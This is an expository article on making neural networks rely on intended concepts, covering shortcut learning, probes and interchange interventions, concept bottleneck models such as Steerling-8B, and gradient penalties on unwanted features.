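# Training objectives that make a neural network rely on intended concepts, and how to check that it does

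## What it means for a network to rely on a concept

Labelled examples rarely determine which of several possible rules a neural network learns. An image classifier can learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and it will score well until it is tested on cows in other settings, such as a beach. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to influence the intermediate features a network learns by adding terms to its training objective. Many of these terms refer to properties a person can name, such as the shape of a beak or the pose of a car. Researchers disagree about which terms to add and whether to constrain the network's internals at all. They also need tests that show whether the network's decisions then depend on the named property.

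### Layers, concepts and shortcuts

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and passes on a new vector. The vector a layer produces for a given input is its activation. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors.

A concept is a property that a person can name and annotate, such as "has a hooked beak" or "is about medicine". Intended concepts are the ones the designers want the network's decision to depend on. An unwanted concept also predicts the label in the training data, but the decision should not depend on it. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses an unwanted concept and works only while that concept correlates with the label.

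*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularize the term "shortcut", and argued that many separate failures of deep learning were the same failure. In one of its examples, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

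Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network on a toy task, classifying images of stars and moons. In the training images, stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but when the researchers broke the link between shape and corner, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the training images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on images from the same distribution can't show which of these rules a network learned. Larger datasets don't solve this problem by themselves, since Geirhos and colleagues found systematic biases in very large ones too.

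### Reading a concept and changing it

To find out whether a layer encodes a concept, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the layer's activations. If the concept can be predicted from the activations, the layer encodes it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) represented a concept as a direction in the space of activations. They fitted a linear boundary between the activations of examples with the concept and those of examples without it. The vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the examples with the concept, is the concept activation vector (CAV). The slope of a class score along the CAV, ∇h(a) · v, measures how sensitive the score is to the concept. Here a is the activation, h is the class score as a function of a, and v is the CAV scaled to length one.

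A network relies on a concept if changing that concept alone, inside the network or in the input, changes the decision. The standard tool for changes inside the network is the interchange intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines it with two inputs. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and records part of an activation, then runs the network on a base input while overwriting that part with the recorded value, and looks at the answer.

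An auxiliary loss is a term that shapes how the network solves its task. Training then minimises

total loss = task loss + λ × auxiliary loss,

where the weight λ sets how much the extra term counts. The simplest auxiliary loss for a concept is the error of a probe on some intermediate layer, with the difference that the error now also changes the network. Geiger and colleagues describe training on several tasks at once in these terms, as probing that is free to alter the model it probes.

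### Two networks that training cannot tell apart

Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers, s and b. The first, s, is +1 if the animal in the picture is cow-shaped and −1 otherwise. The second, b, is +1 if the background is grass and −1 otherwise. The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for any other animal. In the training set, every cow stands on grass and no other animal does, so s = b = y. Two networks share this layer and differ only in the last step, where network A outputs 3s and network B outputs s + 2b. Both predict "cow" when the output is positive.

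Both networks output 3y on every training example. Any loss computed from the outputs is therefore the same for both; the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−3)), is about 0.049. A probe can recover s perfectly from either network because the layer is the same in both.

If the base input is a cow on grass and the source is a different animal on sand, replacing only the base's value of s with the source's gives the layer the values (−1, +1), a combination that never occurred in training. A's output goes from 3 to −3, which changes its answer. B's output goes from 3 to 1, and its answer stays "cow". From any starting point, flipping s while holding b fixed changes A's decision but not B's, so only A relies on the cow's shape, though both networks encode it.

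| | Network A: 3s | Network B: s + 2b |
|---|---|---|
| Output on training data | 3y | 3y |
| Probe accuracy for s | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient of the output with respect to s | 3 | 1 |
| Decision when s alone flips | always changes | never changes |
| Accuracy where b matches the label half the time | 100% | 50% |
| Worst-group accuracy on the same data | 100% | 0% |

B's gradient for s is not zero. Flipping s lowers B's score, and if the score stands for a probability of "cow", that probability drops from about 95% to 73%, which is still above one half. A measure of sensitivity would therefore correctly register some influence of shape on B, even though B's decision always follows the background. The score of Kim and colleagues counts only the sign of the slope, so it is 100% for both networks.

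The choice of examples for the CAV can make things worse. If an analyst takes them from the training set, where s and b are always equal, the natural boundary lies halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the CAV points along both features at once. The slope along the CAV is 3/√2 in both A and B.

A and B perform differently on data where the correlation breaks. If the background agrees with the label only half the time, A is right on every image and B on half of them. B is wrong on every image whose background disagrees with the label, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of examples where a model does worst, is 0%.

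Adding an auxiliary loss for predicting s from the layer would not help repair B. That loss depends only on the layer, which A and B share, and it is already as low as it can go, so it does not favor A over B at any value of λ.

Such a loss would have more effect if s were missing from the layer, and in real networks s may be nearly missing. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that when two image features, such as colour and shape, both predicted the label perfectly, one was always much easier to read from the trained network than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. Sometimes the less readable feature was harder to read than in an untrained network. An auxiliary loss could keep that feature readable, but the later layers might still not use it.

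### The same gap in trained networks

High probe accuracy does not mean that a network uses the property being probed. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still read tense from these networks with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well on networks trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors; accuracy was only 60 to 63% for networks that started from random vectors. The experiment shows that tense was not useful in training, which is a little weaker than showing that the networks ignored it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests use more directly, by removing a property from the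 representation and observing the network's behaviour, and reaches the same conclusion about probe accuracy.

Later work on larger language models found similar results. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed six open Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint on, but in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, pushing the activation along the probe's direction had an effect indistinguishable from that of a random push. The study deliberately used the weakest kind of edit, one direction at one place, so the models may still have used the variable in some other form. Results vary among newer models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found readable relations in all four models it tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions it identified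 only weakly controlled the predictions.

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the category of a seen object can be decoded across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. There is now little dispute that decoding a concept from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, lists "the model uses P" among the conclusions that probing cannot support. It still recommends probes for finding hypotheses, which interventions can then test.

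### Where auxiliary losses came from

The first auxiliary losses of this kind were meant to improve accuracy without adding training examples, not to prevent shortcuts. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) describes a small network that steered a simulated car from a single line of 32 pixels. Caruana added eight outputs, including the positions of the road's edges and centre, all fed by the same hidden layer as the steering output. The steering error was about 16% lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone. Caruana attributed the improvement to features learned for one task becoming available to the others, but also noted that a task can ignore hidden units that don't help it "by keeping the weights connected to them small". Network A ignores b in this way, and a network could ignore s just as easily.

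*Deeply-Supervised Nets* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2014) moved the extra losses into the hidden layers by attaching a classifier to each one and adding its weighted error to the output loss. This was partly because training signals tended to fade or blow up on their way back through many layers. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the method cut the test error from 0.50% to 0.39%. But each hidden classifier predicted the task label, so the method did not favor one concept over another, and in the cow example a network could satisfy it by using b just as well as by using s.

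*Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (Li, Zia and colleagues, 2018) introduced named concepts as training targets for hidden layers. Its network locates the parts of an object in three dimensions, and successively deeper layers are trained to predict intermediate steps toward that answer, such as the object's pose and which of its parts are visible. The objective is a weighted sum, Σ λᵢ lᵢ, with one loss lᵢ for each concept at its own depth. Caruana's method is the special case in which all the losses are applied at the last hidden layer, and Lee and colleagues' method is the case in which every layer predicts the final label. The network was trained only on computer-rendered images but worked on real photographs, and it did better than a network with all the concepts supervised at the last hidden layer.

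To explain why this should help, Li and colleagues give a tiny example with one hidden unit, y = r(w₂ · r(w₁x + b₁) + b₂), where r turns negative numbers into zero. The true weights are w₁ = 3, w₂ = 1, b₁ = −2, b₂ = −7, and the training inputs 1, 2 and 3 all have the answer 0. A wrong network with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3, b₁ = −1, b₂ = −10 fits these perfectly and then fails at x = 4, where it gives 0 and the truth is 3. Supervising the hidden unit rules it out: the true hidden values are 1, 4 and 7, and the wrong network produces 0, 1 and 2. (The paper prints 0, 0 and 1 for the true values, which looks like a slip and does not affect the argument.)

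But another wrong network is still possible. It has the true first layer, with w₂ and b₂ set to zero. Its hidden unit is correct on every input and its training answers are all correct, but its output doesn't depend on the hidden unit. Supervising an intermediate concept narrows the set of solutions without forcing the network to use that concept to compute its answer.

### Shortcuts in language-model agents

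Language-model agents can learn shortcuts, as small image classifiers do. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found them in an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. The agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search the web or run Python code. It trained on 500 factual questions, which call for search, and 500 mathematics problems, which call for code. The experimenters attached an irrelevant tag that looked like a reference to a web index to every factual question. At test time, they put the same tag on mathematics problems.

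On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the agent's search rate rose from 0.9% without the tag to 40.1% with it. The rate rose only 1.4 points for an agent trained on the same questions without the tag. Accuracy hardly differed, at 84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it, so anyone checking only final answers would have missed the shortcut. Other cues reduced accuracy more. One that told the agent how to format its answer raised searching by 9.5 points on the same problems, and accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%.

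The shortcut appeared only where the agent had learned its task. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed flat on mathematics, and tags that hinted at code produced no comparable surge in Python calls. Yang and colleagues conclude that competence makes shortcuts possible. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two tools and one training run per condition. The effect also depended on how often the cue and tool went together. With the formatting cue, it was clear at 80% or more and largely vanished at 70%.

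Their remedy changed the reward rather than the activations. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point of reward for each unnecessary one. Cue-driven searching nearly disappeared, and accuracy stayed about the same. Because the cues were planted and the model is small by current standards, the experiment provides little evidence about how often such shortcuts arise in the largest agents. It does show that an agent can learn them even when it is rewarded for correct answers.

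### Five ways to deal with network B

Researchers would treat network B in different ways. Advocates of concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then compute the answer from those predictions, would cut b off from the output. Others would keep the architecture and penalise the output's dependence on b, or erase b from the layer so that nothing downstream can use it. Geiger and colleagues would train on the interventions themselves, so that the network has to output "not a cow" from the swapped layer (−1, +1). Opponents of all these approaches think designers should keep internal representations out of the loss, change the data or the reward instead, and use probes and interventions only to check the result. The disagreement is about whether a network that learns to predict a concept also comes to use it, whether penalising a measured dependence changes the decision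 or only the measurement, and what evidence is enough to show that a decision depends on a concept.

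## The case for making every decision pass through named concepts

Supporters of concept bottlenecks value them because a person can see which concepts led to an answer, correct one that is wrong, and watch the answer change. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a radiologist working with a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. She might want to know whether it would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur. An ordinary network has no single place where she could change that concept.

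Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue more generally that standard training rewards only good predictions, so nothing makes a network's internal variables match human concepts. People who apply interpretation tools afterwards can only hope that they do. Two training runs can also reach the same accuracy with different internals, so a faithful explanation of one network may not hold for the next. If the designers choose the concepts beforehand and route the output through them, every run has to use the same ones. Madsen and colleagues claim only that this makes the step from concepts to answer readable; the path from pixels to a concept such as "bone spur" stays opaque.

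### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck model consists of a concept encoder g, which takes an input x and produces one number for each named concept, ĉ = g(x), and an answer head f, which computes the answer from those numbers alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that trains each unit to match its concept's label. This requires concept labels for the training data, but not for new inputs.

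The task loss L_Y measures errors in the answer, and the concept loss L_C measures errors in the concepts. In independent training, the encoder learns from the concept labels while the head learns separately, from the true concept values. Sequential training starts with the same encoder but trains the head on the encoder's predictions, so the head can adapt to the encoder's mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

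L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where y is the true answer and cⱼ is the true value of concept j. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary training. A very large λ gives sequential training.

Suppose the encoder looks at a knee X-ray and gives a probability of 0.9 for bone spurs, 0.5 for a narrowed joint space and 0.3 for calcification. A linear head computes

score = 3 × spurs + 4 × narrowing + 1 × calcification − 4

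and predicts severe arthritis if the score is positive. Here the score is 2.7 + 2.0 + 0.3 − 4 = 1.0, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns into a probability of 73%. The largest contribution, 2.7, comes from the spurs. A radiologist who sees that the "spur" is an artefact of the image can replace 0.9 with 0. The score drops to −1.7 and the probability to 15%, so the answer changes. This is a concept intervention.

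The correction left the probability of narrowing at 0.5, although a knee without spurs is also less likely to have a narrowed joint. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) lets a correction to one concept change the others by having the network estimate which of several typical combinations of concepts an image belongs to. Suppose there are two equally likely types of knee. In type A, 98% have spurs and 80% have narrowing; in type B, 82% have spurs and 20% have narrowing. The averages are 0.9 and 0.5, as before. Learning that there is no spur gives A a weight of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 and B a weight of 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, so the probability of type A falls to 10%. The probability of narrowing becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the same head now gives severe arthritis a probability of about 7%. On a standard set of bird photographs, Park's model identified the species correctly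 72.4% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a bottleneck that passes on probabilities and 67.3% for one that passes on yes-or-no values.

### Birds, knees and changed backgrounds

Koh and colleagues tested their models on the same 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They also used about 36,000 knee X-rays that radiologists had graded for arthritis on a four-level scale and assessed for ten signs of the disease, such as bone spurs.

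| Model | Wrong species | Error in knee grade (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Auxiliary concept loss, no bottleneck | 16.2% | 0.425 |

On the knee data, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as a standard network trained on all of it. On the bird data, joint training lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and the other two methods lowered it by more than 6. The most accurate bird classifier had the concept loss but no bottleneck. It predicts the concepts and the answer separately from a shared layer, so changing a concept prediction does not change the answer. Someone who wants to correct the network's reasons on the bird data therefore has to accept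 slightly lower accuracy.

Koh and colleagues tested interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true values, to simulate an expert's corrections. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its head had been trained on true values. In one joint model with a very small λ, true values made the answers slightly worse, because the units no longer matched the concepts they were named after. Interventions also helped on the bird task, but several were needed to make a large difference. That experiment made the method look better than it might in practice, since all birds of a species had the same attribute labels and the simulated expert never made a mistake.

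To test the networks on changed backgrounds, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. In training, each species appeared in one kind of place, and at test time the researchers shuffled the places. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the joint bottleneck in 48.2%. According to Koh and colleagues, the bottleneck did better because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it well.

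As they point out, the benefit depends on the concepts chosen. In the cow example, a bottleneck that passes on only "cow-shaped" would provide no benefit. It stops the answer head from reading b directly, but every cow-shaped animal in the training set stands on grass, so the encoder can output b under the name "cow-shaped" with a concept loss of zero. The shortcut has then moved from the head into the encoder, and nobody would notice it by reading the concept values on the training data.

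### Letting more information through

A list of concepts is rarely complete, and a strict bottleneck discards any information the list doesn't cover. Several variants are designed to recover that information.

Concept whitening, which Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Cynthia Rudin introduced in 2020, keeps the layer at full width. It transforms the layer's coordinates so that each has a variance of one and no two are correlated over the training data, and then rotates them. The rotation is trained to make coordinate j as large as possible on example images of concept j while keeping the axes at right angles. Training alternates between this objective and the task loss. Later layers can still use the remaining, unnamed coordinates freely, so whitening makes concepts easier to find without forcing the answer to pass through them. Whitening also needs data in which the concepts vary separately. If s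 = b in every training image, the two numbers vary along a single direction and no rotation can separate them.

Concept embedding models, introduced by Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues in 2022, represent each concept with a vector instead of a number. The encoder computes two vectors for each concept, c⁺ to represent its presence and c⁻ to represent its absence. The head receives p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻, where p is the predicted probability of the concept. The concept loss applies to p, and an intervention sets p to 0 or 1. Training includes random interventions so that the head learns to respond to them. Because the vectors depend on the input, they can carry details that the concept's name does not cover. This improves accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, but it also makes it harder to tell what information the head is using.

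A side channel leaves the named concepts unchanged and adds a separate route for other information. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* develops this idea with extra, unnamed variables. Koh and colleagues had already noted that information about a bone spur can also travel through the side channel, so correcting the named value may not remove its influence. They suggested a penalty or an adversarial loss to stop the channel from carrying the named concepts.

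Ivaxi Sheth and Samira Ebrahimi Kahou's coop-CBM (2023) still predicts the answer from the concepts but trains the encoder differently. A second head predicts the answer directly from the encoder's features, just before the concept layer, and its error is used as an auxiliary loss. This encourages the encoder to keep features that matter for the task when the concept labels are coarse. A concept orthogonal loss also pulls together the representations of examples that share a concept and pushes different concepts apart. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou reported that coop-CBM was more accurate than standard networks when the test images differed from the training images.

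### Deleting an unwanted concept

Sometimes the bottleneck contains the unwanted concept. Correcting it one image at a time would take too long, so a person might prefer to delete it. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, found that deletion alone can backfire. They used two models that don't need a concept label for every image. PIP-Net uses recurring image patches as concepts, while Post-hoc CBM scores images against short text descriptions using a pretrained model of images and text. Six people marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant, such as "beach" or "forest" for telling waterbirds from landbirds.

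In Post-hoc CBM, deleting the marked concepts lowered worst-group accuracy on the birds from 25.8% to 13.9%. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the model had made little use of the useful concepts in its small set, so the deletion left it little to base predictions on. Retraining on the same images raised accuracy to 33.2%, but the model then relied on other background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo".

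Their method, CBDebug, scores every training image on the deleted concepts and uses the scores to reweight the data. A classifier learns to tell real pairs of scores and class labels from pairs with shuffled labels. An image whose pair has a predicted probability η of being shuffled gets the weight η/(1 − η). Suppose half the animals in a dataset are cows, and 90% of the cows but only 10% of the others stand on grass. Cows on grass make up 45% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. Cows off grass make up 5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of 5. CBDebug also blends unwanted concepts into the low-weight images without changing their labels, for example by mixing bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water.

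With both steps, worst-group accuracy rose to 51.9% for Post-hoc CBM and from 71.9% to 79.4% for PIP-Net. The Post-hoc CBM results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and reweighting alone reached 55.6%, so the experiment doesn't show that blending helps Post-hoc CBM. In another test, which used photographs of faces, a language model marked the concepts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

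The improvement came mostly from changing the data. The bottleneck provided a list that people could go through and mark. Reweighting also needs at least a few examples in which the unwanted concept and the label don't match, and the original cow dataset has none.

### A concept layer on a self-driving car

The Concept Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, adds a bottleneck to a trained network. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) applies it to a planner that had learned from 80 hours of human driving. The planner generates several trajectories, computes an activation and then a reward for each, and picks the one with the highest reward. Kenny and colleagues froze everything up to the activations and replaced the last layer with a concept classifier, followed by a new reward layer that receives only the classifier's output.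 The classifier learned from labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and the reward layer learned to pick the same trajectories as the original planner.

In simulation, CW-Net's driving scores stayed within 1% of the planner's, but its concept detections were much less accurate. Their precision was 23%, so roughly three out of four disagreed with the labels, and their F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, was 0.31 out of 1. If a layer that detects concepts this poorly can still reproduce the planner's driving, its numbers probably carry information that the concept names don't describe.

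Kenny and colleagues then tested the system in a real car, with a safety driver, on a closed course and a private lot. At one point the car kept stopping just before a pickup zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and the car continued once the driver moved it further from some parked cars. However, this test used a variant in which the concept classifier ran alongside the reward layer without feeding into it, so the classifier was a probe and the car's decisions did not pass through its concepts.

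In another situation, the car braked beside a traffic cone while the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked. The team removed the cone, and the car braked in the same place with a similar probability for that concept, which ruled out the cone as the cause. The architecture ensures that the decision came from the concept values as a group. But to show that this particular concept was responsible, the team would have had to change its value alone and see whether the car kept going.

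In the last situation, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%, and the driver became more cautious. The caution was justified because the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists and was choosing trajectories that would have hit this one. A separate rule-based system had been stopping the car.

Kenny and colleagues also presented the three situations to 120 people online. Those who saw the concept explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first guesses than those who saw generic explanations (average ratings of 3.37 and 5.46). The concept explanations evidently helped people understand the car, but they are weaker evidence that each named concept controlled its decisions. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) has since developed a causal version of the wrapper.

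### Labelling concepts for a language model

A bird classifier can work with 112 attributes, but a language model needs a vocabulary that covers almost anything people write about. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs built such a vocabulary for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

The team began with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and split them into 44 million short passages. An existing language model gave each passage about 10 to 15 free-form tags, producing around 14 million different tags. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model named the remaining clusters, and merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts. These range from broad subjects to narrow technical topics, and the final labelling vocabulary also covers tone. A smaller network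 then learned to assign the concepts to text and labelled about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the names made sense to people by showing volunteers the words most strongly associated with a concept. The volunteers found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, other volunteers rated how well different names fitted the words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names borrowed from related concepts.

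This supports the names more than the labels on individual passages. A language model judge rated the relevance of the final network's labels at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means that the concept is at least minimally present. The labels also record only which concepts are present, so a missing label may mean that the concept is absent or that the labelling network overlooked it.

### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder

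Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. In an ordinary language model, the last layer's activation h goes straight to the output head, which gives every possible token a score. Steerling-8B first splits h into

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, with k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ, û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ and ε = h − k̂ − û.

Each known concept i has a predicted probability kᵢ and a learned vector Kᵢ. The model also has about 100,000 unknown concepts, whose meanings nobody chose in advance, with strengths uⱼ and vectors Uⱼ. The input to the output head is k̂ + û + ε, where k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ, û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ, and ε is the remainder. Since the head is linear, the score of token y is k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y, where W_y is the head's vector for that token. Known concept i therefore adds kᵢKᵢ·W_y to the score, and unknown concept j adds uⱼUⱼ·W_y.

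The three parts, k̂, û and ε, always add up to h, the same activation an ordinary model would use, even if k̂ and û are meaningless. So the architecture alone does not force anything through the concepts, and training has to do that. One measure is dropout, which randomly deletes parts of ε during training so that the model can't depend on it too much. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing ε, which forces everything through the known and unknown concepts, but this hurt performance enough that they kept ε.

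The training objective is a weighted sum of four losses:

- **Language modelling.** This is the usual error in predicting masked tokens, computed from h̄.
- **Concept.** The labels describe whole passages, while the model predicts concepts token by token. The loss therefore uses the probability that a concept appears at least once, 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ), where kₜ is its probability at token t. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64, and the loss compares this with the label.
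- **Reconstruction.** The unknown concepts should supply what the labelled ones leave out. The loss is ‖û − (h − k̂*)‖², where k̂* is the value of k̂ computed from the labels.
- **Independence.** This penalises the covariance between k̂ and û, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones.

Madsen and colleagues chose covariance because the output is a linear sum of the parts. But two quantities can have zero covariance and still depend on each other. For example, a number distributed symmetrically around zero has zero covariance with its square, even though it determines the square. The independence loss therefore doesn't rule out every kind of overlap.

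Early in training, Madsen and colleagues gave the model the labelled concepts in place of its own predictions. They gradually phased out the labels, and by the end of a second training stage the model used only its own predictions.

### What the concepts cost in capability

To measure how the concept module affects loss, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, over three orders of magnitude of compute. They tested both diffusion models like Steerling-8B and ordinary models that predict the next token. In each case they fitted the best achievable loss to a power of compute. Adding concepts changed the exponent from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models.

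Taken literally, this means that models with concepts improve faster as compute grows. Madsen and colleagues attribute this mainly to a handicap at small sizes, because the concept module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. They conclude that concepts impose a small disadvantage that doesn't grow with scale. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72. The evidence for much larger models is weaker. For diffusion models with concepts, the 90% interval for the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data runs from about 0.14 to 2.47.

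Steerling-8B did less well against other models. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, while six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025 and trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%. It beat the two oldest, LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but was well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). After training to follow instructions, it scored 33.6% on a partly different set of six benchmarks, where five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

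Concepts are only one possible reason for this gap. The training data contained little mathematics or code, and a poorly chosen masking schedule made the model worse at some tasks late in its first training stage. A second stage, with 150 billion more tokens, reversed much of this decline. The experiments with small models isolate the effect of the concept module much better than these comparisons.

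### How much passes through the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction passes through concepts by adding the absolute values of the known and unknown terms in a token's score, then dividing by the total for all three terms, including the remainder. This share was 85.1% after the first training stage, 87.6% after the second and 89.3% after instruction training, which leaves 10.7% for the remainder.

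The measure counts known and unknown concepts together. A token scores 90% whether its known, unknown and remainder terms are 8, 1 and 1 or 1, 8 and 1, though named concepts account for most of the score only in the first case. The 89.3% is therefore an upper limit on the share that passes through named concepts, and the true share could be far lower. The independence loss, which measures overlap between the two channels, fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second stage, then rose to 2.86 after instruction training.

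The concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model predicts concepts well, because it is an average over more than 33,000 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. The labelling network assigned about eight concepts per passage in its held-out test. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0023. In a more informative test, a language model rated how well the tokens each concept's vector promotes fit the concept's name. The average rating for the final model was 3.81 out of 5.

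Interventions worked less well than in the knee example. To steer the model towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues add the concept's vector to the activations of several layers before the bottleneck. After the first training stage, about a third of the concepts they tested never became active, however strong the steering. The second stage included losses that trained the model to respond to steering, and the model's combined score for expressing the concept and writing well rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Describing the concept in the prompt instead had scored 1.16 with the earlier version of the model.

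## The case for penalising reliance on the wrong concept

A concept bottleneck requires a changed architecture and a list of every concept the answer might need. A penalty leaves the architecture unchanged and requires only a shorter list of concepts that should not affect the answer. The method measures how strongly the output responds to an unwanted concept, such as grass, and adds that measurement to the loss. Training then favours network A, which responds less to grass, over network B. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) states the premise that if an explanation faithfully describes how a model behaves, constraining the explanation should also change the behaviour. This premise can fail, because a network may lower its measured sensitivity without changing its decisions, but penalties have corrected reliance on shortcuts in a range of experiments.

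### Penalising the gradient on marked pixels

The explanation that Ross and colleagues constrain is the input gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input value. An annotator marks the pixels that should not matter, setting A_d to 1 for a marked pixel d and to 0 otherwise. For one image, the loss is

−log ŷ_y + λ₁ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log ŷₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²,

where ŷₖ is the predicted probability of class k, y is the correct class, x_d is the value of pixel d, and the θᵢ are the network's weights. The first term is the usual classification error and the last is a standard penalty on large weights. The middle term squares the gradient on the marked pixels, and images without marks add nothing to it. The network still sees the marked pixels. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty over deleting them because annotators make mistakes.

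They could also have rewarded large gradients on the relevant pixels. They decided against it because even those gradients should often be small when the input is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Designers usually set a weight such as λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out data, but here the held-out data may contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In their tests, setting λ₁ ten times too high or too low made little difference, but a far larger value reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

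"Right for the Right Reasons" (Ross et al., 2017) added a small grey square to a corner of each image in the MNIST set of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square was 255 − 25 × the digit, so it revealed the answer. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Penalising the gradients on the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%. A second experiment joined measurements of flowers and tumours into one table, so that a network could use either to predict the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test set lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. When the gradients on those measurements were penalised in training, accuracy was almost the same with or without them.

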